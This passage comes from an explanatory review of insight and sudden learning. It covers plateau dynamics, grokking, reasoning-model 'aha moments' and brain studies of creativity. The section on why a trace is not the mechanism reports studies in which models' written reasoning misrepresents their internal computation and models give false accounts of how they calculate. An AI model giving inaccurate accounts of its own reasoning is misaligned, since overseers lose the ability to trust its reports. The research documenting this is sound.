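If *s* is 1 and *a* starts at 0.001, the strength takes about 2.4*T* to reach 10% of its final value. If *a* starts at 0.000001, it takes about 5.8*T*. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 2.2*T* in both cases, so a weaker start lengthens the plateau but doesn't change how long the jump takes.

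A network with one weight has no plateau, because its strength follows d*a*/d*t* = (*s* − *a*)/*T* and grows fastest at the start. It reaches 10% of its final strength after 0.1*T*, then takes 2.2*T* to get from 10% to 90%, the same as the two-weight network. The jump in the two-weight network is therefore no faster than learning in the one-weight network, but it looks sudden because so little happened before it.

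Saxe and colleagues also found that a network learns strong associations sooner than weak ones, since the time needed is inversely proportional to *s*. A network with many associations to learn can therefore improve in stages, each with its own plateau and rise. The equation was a reasonable approximation even for a network with more realistic units, though Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. Simon and colleagues report that small starting weights, extra layers and noisier training all strengthen a network's tendency to learn a task one part at a time. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) describes the same pattern as often observed in neural networks, with the error falling much faster than the plateaus before each drop.

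*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the way researchers measure performance can also make gradual progress look sudden. Suppose a problem has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A network that gets each step right half the time will solve 0.1% of the problems. At 90% per step it will solve 35%, and at 99% it will solve 90%. Barez and colleagues conclude that this explains some of the sudden abilities reported in language models but not all, because some jumps also appear in measures without this all-or-nothing threshold.

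### A hidden colour rule

*Abrupt and spontaneous strategy switches emerge in simple regularised neural networks* (Löwe, Touzo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether gradual learning can reproduce people's sudden discovery of a better strategy. In the study, 99 people and 99 networks did the same task. On each trial, a person saw a cloud of 200 orange or purple dots and pressed one of two keys. Some of the dots moved together along a diagonal and the rest moved at random. One key was correct for motion towards the upper left or lower right, and the other for motion towards the upper right or lower left. People learned this from feedback after each choice. When 5% or 10% of the dots moved together, they were right only 60% to 63% of the time.

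For the first 400 trials, colour was unrelated to the correct key. Then, without any announcement, each colour always indicated the same correct key, and anyone who noticed could ignore the motion. Accuracy on the hardest trials had been stable until then, so a jump was good evidence that someone had started to use colour.

To identify sudden switches, Löwe and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each person's accuracy on the hardest trials and measured how steep it was at its midpoint. They did the same for 20 other people, for whom colour never became useful, and counted a switch as sudden if its curve was steeper than all 20 of theirs. By this test, 49 of the 99 people switched suddenly. With only 20 people in the comparison group, about five of the 99 would be expected to pass by chance. The 49 people's accuracy rose from 62% in the 50 trials before the switch to 83% in the 50 trials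 after it, and the change often took only 15 to 30 seconds.

In a questionnaire, 57 people said they had used colour. Of these, 39 had switched suddenly and 18 had not. The other ten of the 49 people who switched suddenly did not report using colour. The questions covered the rule but not whether people had felt an aha moment.

The networks were about as simple as a network can be. Each had one input for motion and one for colour, and multiplied each input by a weight and a "gate", which works like a setting for attention:

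output = (motion gate × motion weight × motion) + (colour gate × colour weight × colour)

The network chose a key based on the sign of its output plus a little noise. After each trial, gradient descent slightly adjusted the weights and gates, with random noise in every adjustment. A penalty also pulled the gates, but not the weights, towards zero. Such penalties, known as regularisation, tend to reduce a network's reliance on unnecessary inputs.

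By the same test of steepness, 46 of the 99 networks switched suddenly. On average they switched 175 trials after the colour rule began, compared with 130 for people, and the delays varied widely in both groups. These similarities are partly built in, because Löwe and colleagues chose the learning rate to match people's average speed, and the number of networks that switch depends on the amount of noise and the strength of the penalty. The results show that gradual learning can match people's behaviour, but not that people learn this way.

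The researchers could explain why only some networks switched. While colour was useless, the penalty held the colour gate near zero. Noise pushed the colour weight away from zero, further in some networks than in others, but this did not affect their choices because the gate was closed. Once colour became useful, the gate grew at a rate that depended on the colour weight. A large weight helped the gate overcome the penalty, and the gate and the weight then strengthened each other, much as the two weights do in the equation above. If the weight was small, the gate usually stayed almost closed.

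Measurements and interventions support this explanation. When the colour rule began, the colour weights averaged 1.2 in networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in the others, while their gates were the same. Löwe and colleagues trained 99 new networks and set their weights at that point to the averages from the networks that had switched. The share that switched suddenly rose from 46.5% to 70.7%. Without noise in the adjustments, no network switched suddenly, and a stronger penalty made sudden switches rarer and later. Networks with no penalty, or with one that pulls less strongly on small gates, found the colour rule sooner and did better on the task. But they behaved less like people, because their delays did not vary as widely and they did not divide into those that switched and those that did not.

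Löwe and colleagues call what the closed gate hides "silent knowledge". The term fits the trials between the start of the rule and the switch, when the network was learning about colour but its choices did not yet show it. It fits the earlier trials less well, because the colour weight then came from noise and could not contain information about a rule that did not exist yet.

The study explains behaviour, not experience, as its authors emphasise. They assert, without having tested it, that present-day machines cannot have aha moments because machines lack awareness of their own thinking. They also suggest that in people, a sudden change in behaviour might itself produce the feeling of insight. If so, the feeling would not need a special mechanism for finding solutions either.

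The model also does not predict which people will switch. The researchers matched each network to a participant with the same accuracy before the colour rule began, but whether a network switched did not predict better than chance whether its participant did. They can trace a network's switch to the noise that happened to enlarge its colour weight, but for people they can only explain why some might switch and others not.

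### Grokking

The colour networks only had to strengthen a connection they already had, but in grokking, a network develops a new way of solving a problem long after it has memorised the answers to its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this in 2022, using small transformers and tasks such as modular addition. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, so on a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. The network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. It soon gets all the training sums right but does little better than guessing on new ones. After thousands more training steps, its accuracy on the new sums rises sharply.

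In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that one of these networks had learned. The network places the numbers from 0 to 112 around several circles, representing each number *n* by cos(2π*kn*/113) and sin(2π*kn*/113). The whole number *k* is different for each circle and determines how many times the numbers wrap around it. To add two numbers, the network combines their positions using rules from school trigonometry, such as

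cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

This gives the position of the sum on each circle. Sums above 112 need no special treatment, because going past the top of a circle leads back to the start. Finally, the network gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly the sum over all the circles of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to be added. For the right answer, every circle contributes 1, the highest possible value. A single circle would not separate the answers well, since with *k* = 1 an answer that is wrong by one still scores 0.998. But with *k* = 50 the same wrong answer scores −0.94, so a few circles together make the right answer stand out.

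Once the researchers knew the algorithm, they could look for it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They used numbers called progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed inside a network even when its behaviour has not changed. One measure was how well the network did when they kept only the circles it eventually relied on. Another was how much worse it did on the training sums when they removed those circles. Both began to change during the plateau, while accuracy on new sums was still poor.

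In Barez and colleagues' summary, the network first memorises the training sums. The new algorithm then grows gradually alongside the memorised answers, which still interfere on new sums. Accuracy jumps when the algorithm is complete and training removes the parts of the network that did the memorising. The change inside the network is therefore much more gradual than the change in its behaviour.

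Weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps shrinking all the weights, may explain why a network that already gets every training sum right goes on to learn an algorithm. Memorising more sums takes larger weights, while the algorithm needs weights of about the same size however many sums there are. With enough training sums, the algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay gradually favours it. This account correctly predicted that a network which had learned the algorithm would go back to memorising if researchers continued training it on far fewer examples.

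Weight decay is not always necessary, however. Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a network that has to sort examples into two classes. One "core" feature always indicates the right class, but its signal is weak, with size ε. There are also *d* irrelevant features with random values. With only *n* training examples, some irrelevant features will match the right answers by accident, and the network quickly uses these matches to get most of its training examples right. Meanwhile the core feature passes through two multiplied weights. Without weight decay, its strength approximately follows the plateau-and-jump equation, with *s* = 1 and

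*T* = 1/(ε(1 − *d*/*n*))

With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant features, *T* is 100 if ε is 0.1 and 1,000 if ε is 0.01, so a clue that is ten times weaker takes ten times as long to have an effect. In experiments, accuracy on new examples reached 95% at about the times the theory predicted. Moderate weight decay delayed this, and too much prevented the network from reaching 95% at all.

Gning and Dohmatob deliberately give their network the core feature as an input, so it only has to learn to rely on that feature, whereas the network that learned modular addition had to construct its circles. Their equation explains how long a useful feature can go unused, but not how a network constructs one, which they name as the natural next problem.

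### Predicting the jump

Nanda and colleagues could recognise the early signs of the algorithm because they already knew what it would become. Predicting a jump before it happens would be stronger evidence of understanding. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) sets out three requirements for this. A single measurable quantity should change before the jump in experiments that manipulate it, predict the jump with known accuracy, and have a threshold that stays the same across tasks and training runs. According to the paper, no earlier account of grokking met all three.

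One candidate warning sign of a sudden solution is how much the order of the training examples affects the network. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) updates a network on one small batch of examples and then another, repeats this from the same starting weights with the order reversed, and measures how far apart the two results are. A large difference means that the error changes in a complicated way around the network's current weights.

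Xu used this measure on two tasks. In one, networks turned commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, networks trained on only 50 sequences tracked how deeply brackets were nested. Among the runs that grokked, the measure rose sharply beforehand in 11 of 12 on the command task and all 15 on the bracket task. Only two runs failed to grok, which is too few to show how often the measure would give a false alarm.

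Xu also intervened in training. Increasing the effect of order made grokking happen about 32% sooner on the command task and 50% sooner on the bracket task, but made no difference on modular arithmetic. Blocking weight changes outside the main direction of training delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks. This suggests that the measure is related to the cause of the jump, but the networks were small, with at most about 1.5 million weights.

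Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, since researchers find the signal after training has finished and then trace it back through saved copies of the model. They also report that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to large language models, which train on far more data and usually process each example only a few times.

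Language models show similar patterns. In 2025 Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention circuits a model uses to recall facts form during a plateau, before its recall improves rapidly. The induction heads behind the "Aunt Sally" example form within a short period of training. In the models Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, they formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, while the models became much better at using earlier text.

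To test whether the heads caused this improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the network's design so that a single layer of attention could do what normally takes two. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models gained it earlier in training. Even this abrupt change may have gradual parts. In a later study of simplified models, many heads each developed the behaviour gradually, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement.

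### From networks to human insight

These results show that gradual learning can produce a sudden solution, so a sudden solution does not require a special process. They do not show that human insight comes from gradual learning. People in the dot task could have tested one rule after another until they reached colour, as the rats described earlier seem to have done. That would also produce sudden switches, after varying delays and only in some people, so we cannot tell from these features which process took place.

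To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to measure brain activity before the switch. If Löwe and colleagues' model is right, the link between colour and choice should grow stronger while behaviour still shows almost no sign of it. If people instead test colour only when the idea occurs to them, there may be no such build-up. So far the evidence that the model applies to brains is indirect. Löwe and colleagues mention a follow-up study in which a feature of brain waves during a nap predicted who would have the insight. Earlier work had indirectly linked this feature to regularisation.

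The time scale is less of a problem for the dot task than for grokking. People took about six minutes on average to discover the colour rule, at just under three seconds a trial. Feedback is a bigger problem, because the networks learn by comparing each choice with the correct answer. In a control experiment with 61 people, researchers gave instructions instead of feedback, and many people still switched suddenly. They might have used the easy trials to correct themselves, since the motion showed the right answer. If so, the model could still apply, but it would need to explain how the brain produces this error signal.

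Someone working on the four trees puzzle has even less to learn from, with a single problem and no feedback. A network that groks modular addition also changes how it represents a problem, but only after thousands of corrections. Past learning can explain why a person knows about hills and pyramids, and perhaps why one person is more likely than another to think of them. But it does not explain what changes in the few minutes a person spends solving the puzzle.

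During those minutes, the activity of neurons might change while the connections between them stay much the same. The plateau-and-jump equation applies to anything that grows in proportion to its own size until it reaches a limit, so it could describe the activity of a weakly active idea as well as the size of a weight. Jung-Beeman and colleagues propose a broadly similar process for word puzzles, in which the answer gains activation until it becomes conscious. But scanners and scalp electrodes are too coarse to show how the activity for one idea grows.

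A solution can also appear suddenly while a trained network works on a single problem, with its weights fixed. Medeiros (2026), in *TACIT*, trained a network to turn a picture of a maze into a picture of its solution, with the correct path in red, through a series of small steps. Medeiros followed 20 mazes and detected no part of the path until 70% of the way through the process. By 72%, 99.6% of the path was there, which Medeiros compares to a eureka moment.

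The jump may, however, come from how Medeiros detected the path. During training, the network learned to move steadily from the unsolved picture to the solved one, so the pixels on the path turned gradually from white to red. Medeiros also describes a faint pink path in the first third of the process. If a pixel counts as part of the path only once it is red enough, all the path's pixels will start to count at nearly the same time. That would explain why the jump came at exactly the same point in every maze. The network also found the path almost as accurately in five large steps as in 100 small ones, so it probably did nothing special at 70%. Language models that reason in text are a better comparison with human insight, because they can try an approach, fail and switch to another while working on a single problem.

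## Whether reasoning models have moments of insight

Reasoning models sometimes switch approaches partway through a problem, and the text they write can read like a report of sudden insight. But these switches often leave the answer unchanged or accompany wrong answers, and researchers have not yet shown that a model solved a problem because it came to represent the problem differently.

### How reward produces long traces

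A reasoning model is a language model that engineers have trained to write out a reasoning trace before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained one called DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It started from a "base" model, which had only learned to continue text, and gave it questions with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for using the right format, but nothing rewarded or penalised the reasoning itself. The training program then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

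advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, and all 16 otherwise score the same, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and the tokens in wrong attempts less likely. If longer traces lead to correct answers more often, this training makes traces longer. During training, R1-Zero's traces became steadily longer, and its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

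Some of the growth may have been a side effect of the training method. Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025) point out that it divides each adjustment by the length of the attempt. A long wrong attempt therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which encourages long wrong answers.

### DeepSeek's "aha moment"

DeepSeek's example of an "aha moment" comes from a partly trained version of R1-Zero. The problem was to find the sum of the real solutions of

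√(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*

where *a* is greater than 1. The trace squares both sides twice, which produces an awkward equation containing *x*⁴. It then breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. But the new attempt also begins by squaring both sides, and the published excerpt ends as it considers doing so again. The excerpt shows the model going back over its work, but not seeing the problem differently. One way to see it differently would be to solve for *a* instead of *x*, because the awkward equation contains no power of *a* higher than *a*² and is easy to solve that way.

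DeepSeek also used "aha moment" to describe a change during training. The word "wait" was nearly absent from early traces, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. The engineers doubled the maximum length of an attempt at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the increase. Whatever the cause, a sudden change during training, as in grokking, is different from a sudden solution to a single problem.

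Liu and colleagues objected that such phrases appear before any training by reward. When they gave DeepSeek's base model 500 mathematics questions, its answers included "Aha! I can use this" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero wrote such phrases more often, but this did not necessarily make its answers more accurate. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model's training data contained many reasoning traces. It also says it largely engineered the vivid style of its later model, DeepSeek-R1. People and another language model rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces to sound more conversational, and DeepSeek trained R1 on the rewritten traces.

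In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of many openly available models. In 18 training runs that used only reward and started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. By contrast, 13 of 14 such base models began to use it after training on example reasoning traces. The researchers also taught a small model to write "Wait" and then trained it by reward. Afterwards, the word did not appear once in a sample of three million tokens, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%.

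A model can become much better at mathematics without writing "wait", so counting the word is a poor way to count insights. The word still carries some information about errors. When Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic error into a solution, a model trained by reward wrote "wait" within two sentences 73.7% of the time, compared with 25.4% when there was no error.

### A million traces

d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested whether changes of strategy lead to better answers. They saved copies of their models, called checkpoints, throughout training. By their definition, an "aha" event occurs for a particular problem at a particular checkpoint if three conditions hold:

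- at all earlier checkpoints, the model nearly always failed the problem
- at those checkpoints, it rarely changed strategy partway through an attempt
- at this checkpoint, attempts that include a change of strategy are correct more often than attempts in general

The models worked on three kinds of problem. Cryptic crossword clues hide instructions for wordplay behind a misleading surface meaning. MATH-500 is a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. In Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights attempted all three, while a 7-billion-weight version and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, attempted only the mathematics. The three models produced more than a million traces in total. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged which traces contained a change of strategy, or "shift".

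Only about 6.3% of traces contained a shift. In the smallest model, 2.57% of traces with a shift ended in a correct answer, compared with 16.44% of those without. These totals exaggerate the difference, because most of the shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved either way. But the pattern was similar in mathematics alone, where the smallest model was right in 14.4% of traces with a shift and 32.7% of those without. For the 7-billion-weight model, the figures were 28.2% and 66.1%. Crosswords may be an exception. In one comparison, traces with a shift were right about twice as often, but the difference was not statistically significant once d'Aliberti and Ribeiro controlled for the clue.

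Events that met all three conditions were rarer still, at 1.79% of samples. This is evidence against the idea that reasoning models regularly solve problems through sudden changes of strategy. It doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may change strategy mainly in attempts that are already going wrong.

The researchers then triggered reconsideration themselves. After a first attempt, they ran the model again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 percentage points. That figure covers all the attempts, but the gain was larger when the model had been uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for each token is

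*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the *p*'s are the probabilities of all the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and high when many are about equally likely. The model's spontaneous shifts did not become reliably helpful even when entropy was high. A well-timed prompt can therefore help a model that doesn't reconsider effectively by itself, though the experiment does not show what changed inside the model.

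These models were small and trained only briefly. The smallest improved from just 31% to 35% on MATH-500 over 950 steps, whereas R1-Zero, which has hundreds of times as many weights, trained for 10,400 steps. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and again found few shifts. But it answered only 54.3% of the problems correctly when it did not shift, while *DeepSeek-R1* reports an overall score of 97.3% on the same benchmark, so the test may not have shown how R1 normally reasons.

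Using a language model as the judge is another weakness. GPT-4o's labels for the mathematics traces agreed well with people's, but it counted only shifts marked by explicit cues such as "wait", so it would miss changes of approach without such cues. Kou and colleagues found that such judges can be badly wrong. In one case, the judge's labels showed a model revising its work less often after training, with the rate falling from 26.0% to 12.9%, while human experts' labels for the same sentences showed a rise from 1.3% to 15.9%.

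### Rebus puzzles

A rebus represents a phrase through pictures or the arrangement of words, as when "stand" printed beneath the letter "I" means "I understand". Solving one often requires reinterpreting what is on the page, such as treating a word's position as part of the message. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 0.53 aha moments per rebus in models' reasoning traces, compared with 0.03 per MATH-500 problem. MATH-500 may therefore be poorly suited to studying insight.

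Guo and colleagues gave 300 Chinese and 100 English rebuses to 11 models. They divided each trace into steps and tracked the candidate answers, the clues the model had used, and how well those clues supported its current answer. They scored each of these from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores to judge whether a new interpretation was better than the last. A change counted as a substantive aha only if it had an identifiable trigger and the model gave evidence for its new interpretation.

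For all 11 models, final answers were more accurate than first answers in traces that showed both. Qwen 3.8 Max, the best performer overall, improved from 50.0% to 58.4%. It corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and abandoned 5.9% of its right ones. So revision can help, at least when stronger models work on puzzles that call for reinterpretation.

However, the models failed to adopt 7.7% to 60.2% of the better interpretations they reached, depending on the model. When a trace contained a statement that an answer conflicted with a clue, the model made no effective revision in 32.7% to 66.9% of cases.

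Earlier reasoning may partly explain why models keep wrong answers. Guo and colleagues stopped Qwen 3.7 Plus at 60 points where it had a wrong answer and had detected a conflict. When it continued with its earlier reasoning in view, it kept the wrong answer 56.7% of the time. When they removed that reasoning but left a summary of the evidence and the conflict, it kept the wrong answer only 25.0% of the time. This resembles a person stuck at an impasse because of an earlier assumption. But the share of correct answers rose only from 10.0% to 18.3%, so the model often dropped the wrong answer without finding the right one. Some of the difficulty was in reading the picture, because describing its contents raised accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points in three models.

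The visible text ranged from an average of 105 characters per puzzle for GPT-5.6 Sol to more than 19,000 for Kimi K3. A hundred characters can contain very little reasoning, so the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show little about how it solves a rebus. Guo and colleagues also caution that even a full trace cannot establish whether an aha moment happened inside the model.

### Why a trace is not the mechanism

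A reasoning trace can affect the answer, because each token becomes input for the next. But rewarding correct answers does not require the trace to describe the model's internal computation accurately. Language models also produce false explanations of how they do simple arithmetic.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested how well traces match what happens inside DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. On multiple-choice questions, they tried to predict the model's final answer from each point in the trace, either by using a probe to read the model's activations or by cutting the trace short and making the model answer immediately. For comparison, they had a separate language model read the text so far and report whether the reasoning had reached an answer.

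On easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the first two methods could predict the answer long before it appeared in the text. When one question asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted R1's final answer with over 90% confidence from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to "recall" the term and went through all four options three times. The early answers are especially good evidence that much of the later text was unnecessary, because the model could often give the same answer without it. On graduate-level science questions, the three methods improved at more similar rates, particularly for R1, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer as it wrote.

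On the easier questions, expressions of sudden realisation, backtracking and reconsideration were about twice as common per step when the probe's confidence did not stay high throughout, so they were not just for show. In one trace about the programming language Python, the probe's prediction changed at around the time a difference between two versions of the language appeared in the text. But the timing was inconsistent across many traces. The words tended to follow a change in the predicted answer in some tests and came before it in others. A written "aha" is therefore an unreliable guide to when the answer changed inside the model, and an even less reliable guide to why it changed.

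### Activations around a change of course

Several studies have examined models' activations at the points where they reconsider. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) decoded the activations of a 7-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model as it was about to write "Wait". Words that mark a turning point became prominent around layer 18, and "Wait" entered the 20 most likely words at layer 21. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features active just before "wait" that made the word more or less likely. Altering these features produced different behaviours, including starting again, recalling facts and double-checking.

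Part of this machinery may exist before a model learns to reason at length. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction taken from a base model's activations made the version trained to reason backtrack more when added to that version's activations. The direction seems to represent something more abstract than words such as "wait", because it did more than make them more likely.

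*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this kind of backtracking depends partly on confidence. Across three models with 32 billion weights each, 84% to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, although the models typically proposed it five to nine times. Most of the reconsidering after a first answer therefore did not produce a different one.

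At each proposed answer, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a "confidence direction". Adding this direction after an intermediate answer shortened the remaining text by an average of 1,323 tokens, with little effect on accuracy. Subtracting it lengthened the text by 2,511 tokens. This intervention, called steering, shows that the direction can influence whether a model stops or reconsiders. Cheng and colleagues note that it does not show that the model normally relies on the direction to the same extent.

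These experiments begin to explain when a model reconsiders, but not how it finds a better idea. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that "wait" often appears shortly before or after a jump in the probability of an answer. When it appears after the jump, the model may only be checking an answer it already has. To explain an insight, researchers would need to find the change that made the new answer likely and show that blocking that change prevents the solution.

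### The strongest models

The strongest models of late 2026 are still largely untested in this way. Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of models whose weights are private, and may see only a little of the reasoning text. Kou and colleagues also point out that their findings about "wait" may not apply to training by reward at the largest scale. We also don't know whether changes of strategy become more useful when a strong model works for hours on a problem near the limit of its ability, where a new approach matters most.

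To study the Erdős disproof, OpenAI could inspect the activations at the point where the model turns to number fields. It could also cut the reasoning trace at various earlier points and let the model continue many times from each, to see when that approach becomes likely. Finally, it could suppress any related features to test whether the model still finds the construction.

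## What brain studies explain about creative thinking

Brain studies show which networks of regions take part when people think of new ideas, and the connections among these regions weakly predict who will have more creative ideas. Experiments with electrodes in patients' brains suggest that one of these networks helps produce the ideas. But no study has traced how the networks produce any particular idea.

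### The alternate uses task

Most of these studies use the alternate uses task, in which people think of unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick. Psychologists call this divergent thinking because the task has many possible answers, whereas the word puzzles in insight experiments have only one. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) lists four things the task can measure: the number of ideas (fluency), the number of categories they fall into (flexibility), how detailed they are (elaboration) and how novel and uncommon they are (originality).

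One way to score originality is to count how many other people had the same idea. *The default network is causally linked to creative thinking* (Shofty, Gonen and colleagues, 2022) compared each answer with those of 92 healthy adults. An answer scored 0 if more than 5% of them had given it, 1 if 2–5% had, and 2 if it was rarer. Using a shoe as a door stopper (14.1%) scored 0, banging it to make a noise (2.1%) scored 1, and putting it on your head for balance training (1.08%) scored 2.

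Other researchers rely on judges to score creativity. Beaty, Kenett and colleagues (2018), in *Robust prediction of individual creative ability from brain functional connectivity*, gave people in a scanner 12 seconds to think about each object and five seconds to say their most creative idea into a microphone. Four trained raters scored the ideas on a single scale from 1 to 5 that combined how uncommon, remote and clever they were. Software can now do similar scoring, and Domanti and colleagues cite a program whose scores correlated at 0.81 with people's.

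The task leaves out much of creative work. Participants don't have to find out whether their idea works, revise it or bring years of training to it, as Royen did. Beaty and colleagues did find, however, that people's scores on such tests correlated at 0.54 with their self-reported creative activities and achievements in the arts and sciences. Orwig, Setton and colleagues (2023) tried to get beyond laboratory tests in *Creativity at rest* by scanning 27 creative experts and 26 other people.

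### Generating and evaluating ideas

The leading account involves two brain networks. The default mode network, which includes regions along the midline of the brain and towards the back of the parietal lobes, is more active when people daydream or remember than when they attend to their surroundings. The executive control network, mainly at the sides of the frontal and parietal lobes, helps people pursue a goal and suppress obvious responses. Activity in one network often falls when activity in the other rises.

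On this account, the default mode network generates ideas by retrieving memories and imagining situations, the salience network picks out promising candidates and passes them on, and the control network evaluates and revises them. This resembles blind variation and selective retention, with brain regions assigned to each stage. But the control network may also guide the search from the start by keeping the goal active, in which case the stages overlap.

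*Default and Executive Network Coupling Supports Creative Idea Production* (Beaty, Benedek and colleagues, 2015) found some evidence for this sequence. As people thought of new uses, activity in the default mode network became coordinated first with that in the salience network and later with that in the control network. The account predicts this order, but the order does not show that the first stage produced ideas or that the last one judged them. *Neural dynamics during the generation and evaluation of creative and non-creative ideas* (2025) still described how the networks work during the two stages as "far from understood".

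### Predicting who is creative

The 2018 study by Beaty and colleagues tested whether connections among these networks predict how creative a person is. The team divided the brains of 163 people into 268 regions and calculated how closely activity in each pair of regions rose and fell together while people thought of new uses. In 224 of the 35,778 pairs, a stronger connection went with more creative ideas. Chance alone would produce roughly 180 such links, so it was more important to test whether the links could predict the scores of people whose data had not helped to select them.

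The researchers left out one person at a time, selected the links using the other 162, and fitted a straight line:

predicted creativity = *a* + *b* × (sum of the person's connection strengths)

They then used the line to predict the missing person's score. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.30, accounting for about 9% of the variation between people. When the team applied the same 224 links to two groups of Austrians who did similar tasks in a scanner, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.28. For 405 people in China scanned at rest, the correlation was only 0.13, which accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

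The links did not predict intelligence in the Chinese group. They also did not predict creativity from scans of people naming ordinary properties of objects, so they seem to reflect something about thinking of new ideas. Many of the best-connected regions belonged to the default mode, salience and control networks, as the account predicts. A second set of links, in which stronger connections went with less creative ideas, was less reliable. It did not predict creativity in the Austrian groups, and in the Chinese group the relationship was reversed.

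Later research has looked at how often the brain's pattern of connections changes. *High transition frequencies of dynamic functional connectivity states in the creative brain* reports that among 180 volunteers, those whose patterns changed more often at rest scored higher on a drawing-based creativity test. In a 2025 study of 2,433 people in five countries, Qunlin Chen and colleagues found that the number of switches between the default mode and control networks at rest predicted creativity but not intelligence. People did best when the balance between the networks did not tip too far either way. In a separate group of 31 people, switching was more frequent while thinking of creative ideas than during a control task.

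Chen and colleagues' sample makes it unlikely that the link between switching and creativity is a fluke. But most participants were lying still with no problem to solve, so the result is about which people tend to have creative ideas and can't show what happens when someone has one.

### Stimulating the default mode network

If the default mode network generates ideas, disrupting it should make people produce fewer or worse ideas. Researchers have tested this in patients who needed electrodes in or on their brains for medical reasons. These electrodes can stimulate the brain far more precisely than a current through the scalp.

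Shofty and colleagues studied 13 patients who were kept awake during brain tumour surgery so that surgeons could avoid areas needed for speech. Before the operation, the team used fMRI to locate each patient's default mode network. During surgery, the patients did the alternate uses task for five objects without stimulation, then for five others while a weak current disrupted a spot on the cortex about two millimetres across. The team targeted a spot inside the default mode network in nine patients and outside it in the other four.

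Patients thought of fewer uses for objects during brain stimulation, but the uses were no less original. The drop was about the same whether or not the planned stimulation site was in the default mode network. Tiredness or harder objects might also explain the drop, since everyone did the task first without stimulation and then with it, using different objects.

Shofty and colleagues suspected that the stimulation had missed some of its targets, because the brain can shift during surgery. They used the earlier scans to find which regions were connected to the spot the surgeon had actually stimulated, and regrouped the patients accordingly. Fluency fell more in patients whose stimulated spot was connected to something resembling a typical default mode network. This supports the account, but the researchers chose the new grouping after the planned comparison had failed, and it included only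 13 people.

Bartoli, Devara and colleagues studied 13 people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in their brains, in *Default mode network electrophysiological dynamics and causal role in creative thinking* (2024). Recordings from 333 sites in the default mode network showed that the alternate uses task engaged the network most strongly early in each trial, while mind wandering engaged it more later. The early engagement during the creative task is consistent with the network having a role in generating ideas.

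The team then stimulated the network in nine of the patients during the second of three blocks of trials. Originality fell, while the number of ideas stayed about the same. Shofty and colleagues had found the reverse, though Shofty was also senior author on the later paper. Small samples or the different sites may explain the conflict. Most of the electrodes in the second study were near the midline at the front of the brain, which surgeons did not reach in the first. All the stimulated sites in the second study were in the default mode network, so the experiment could not show whether stimulating other areas would have had the same effect.

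Together, the two experiments are evidence that the default mode network contributes to creative thinking, but their results conflict on what it contributes. Stimulation might stop the network from producing ideas, or it might disturb other regions that depend on input from the network, as silencing Nif did in the zebra finches.

### Changes in creativity after brain disease

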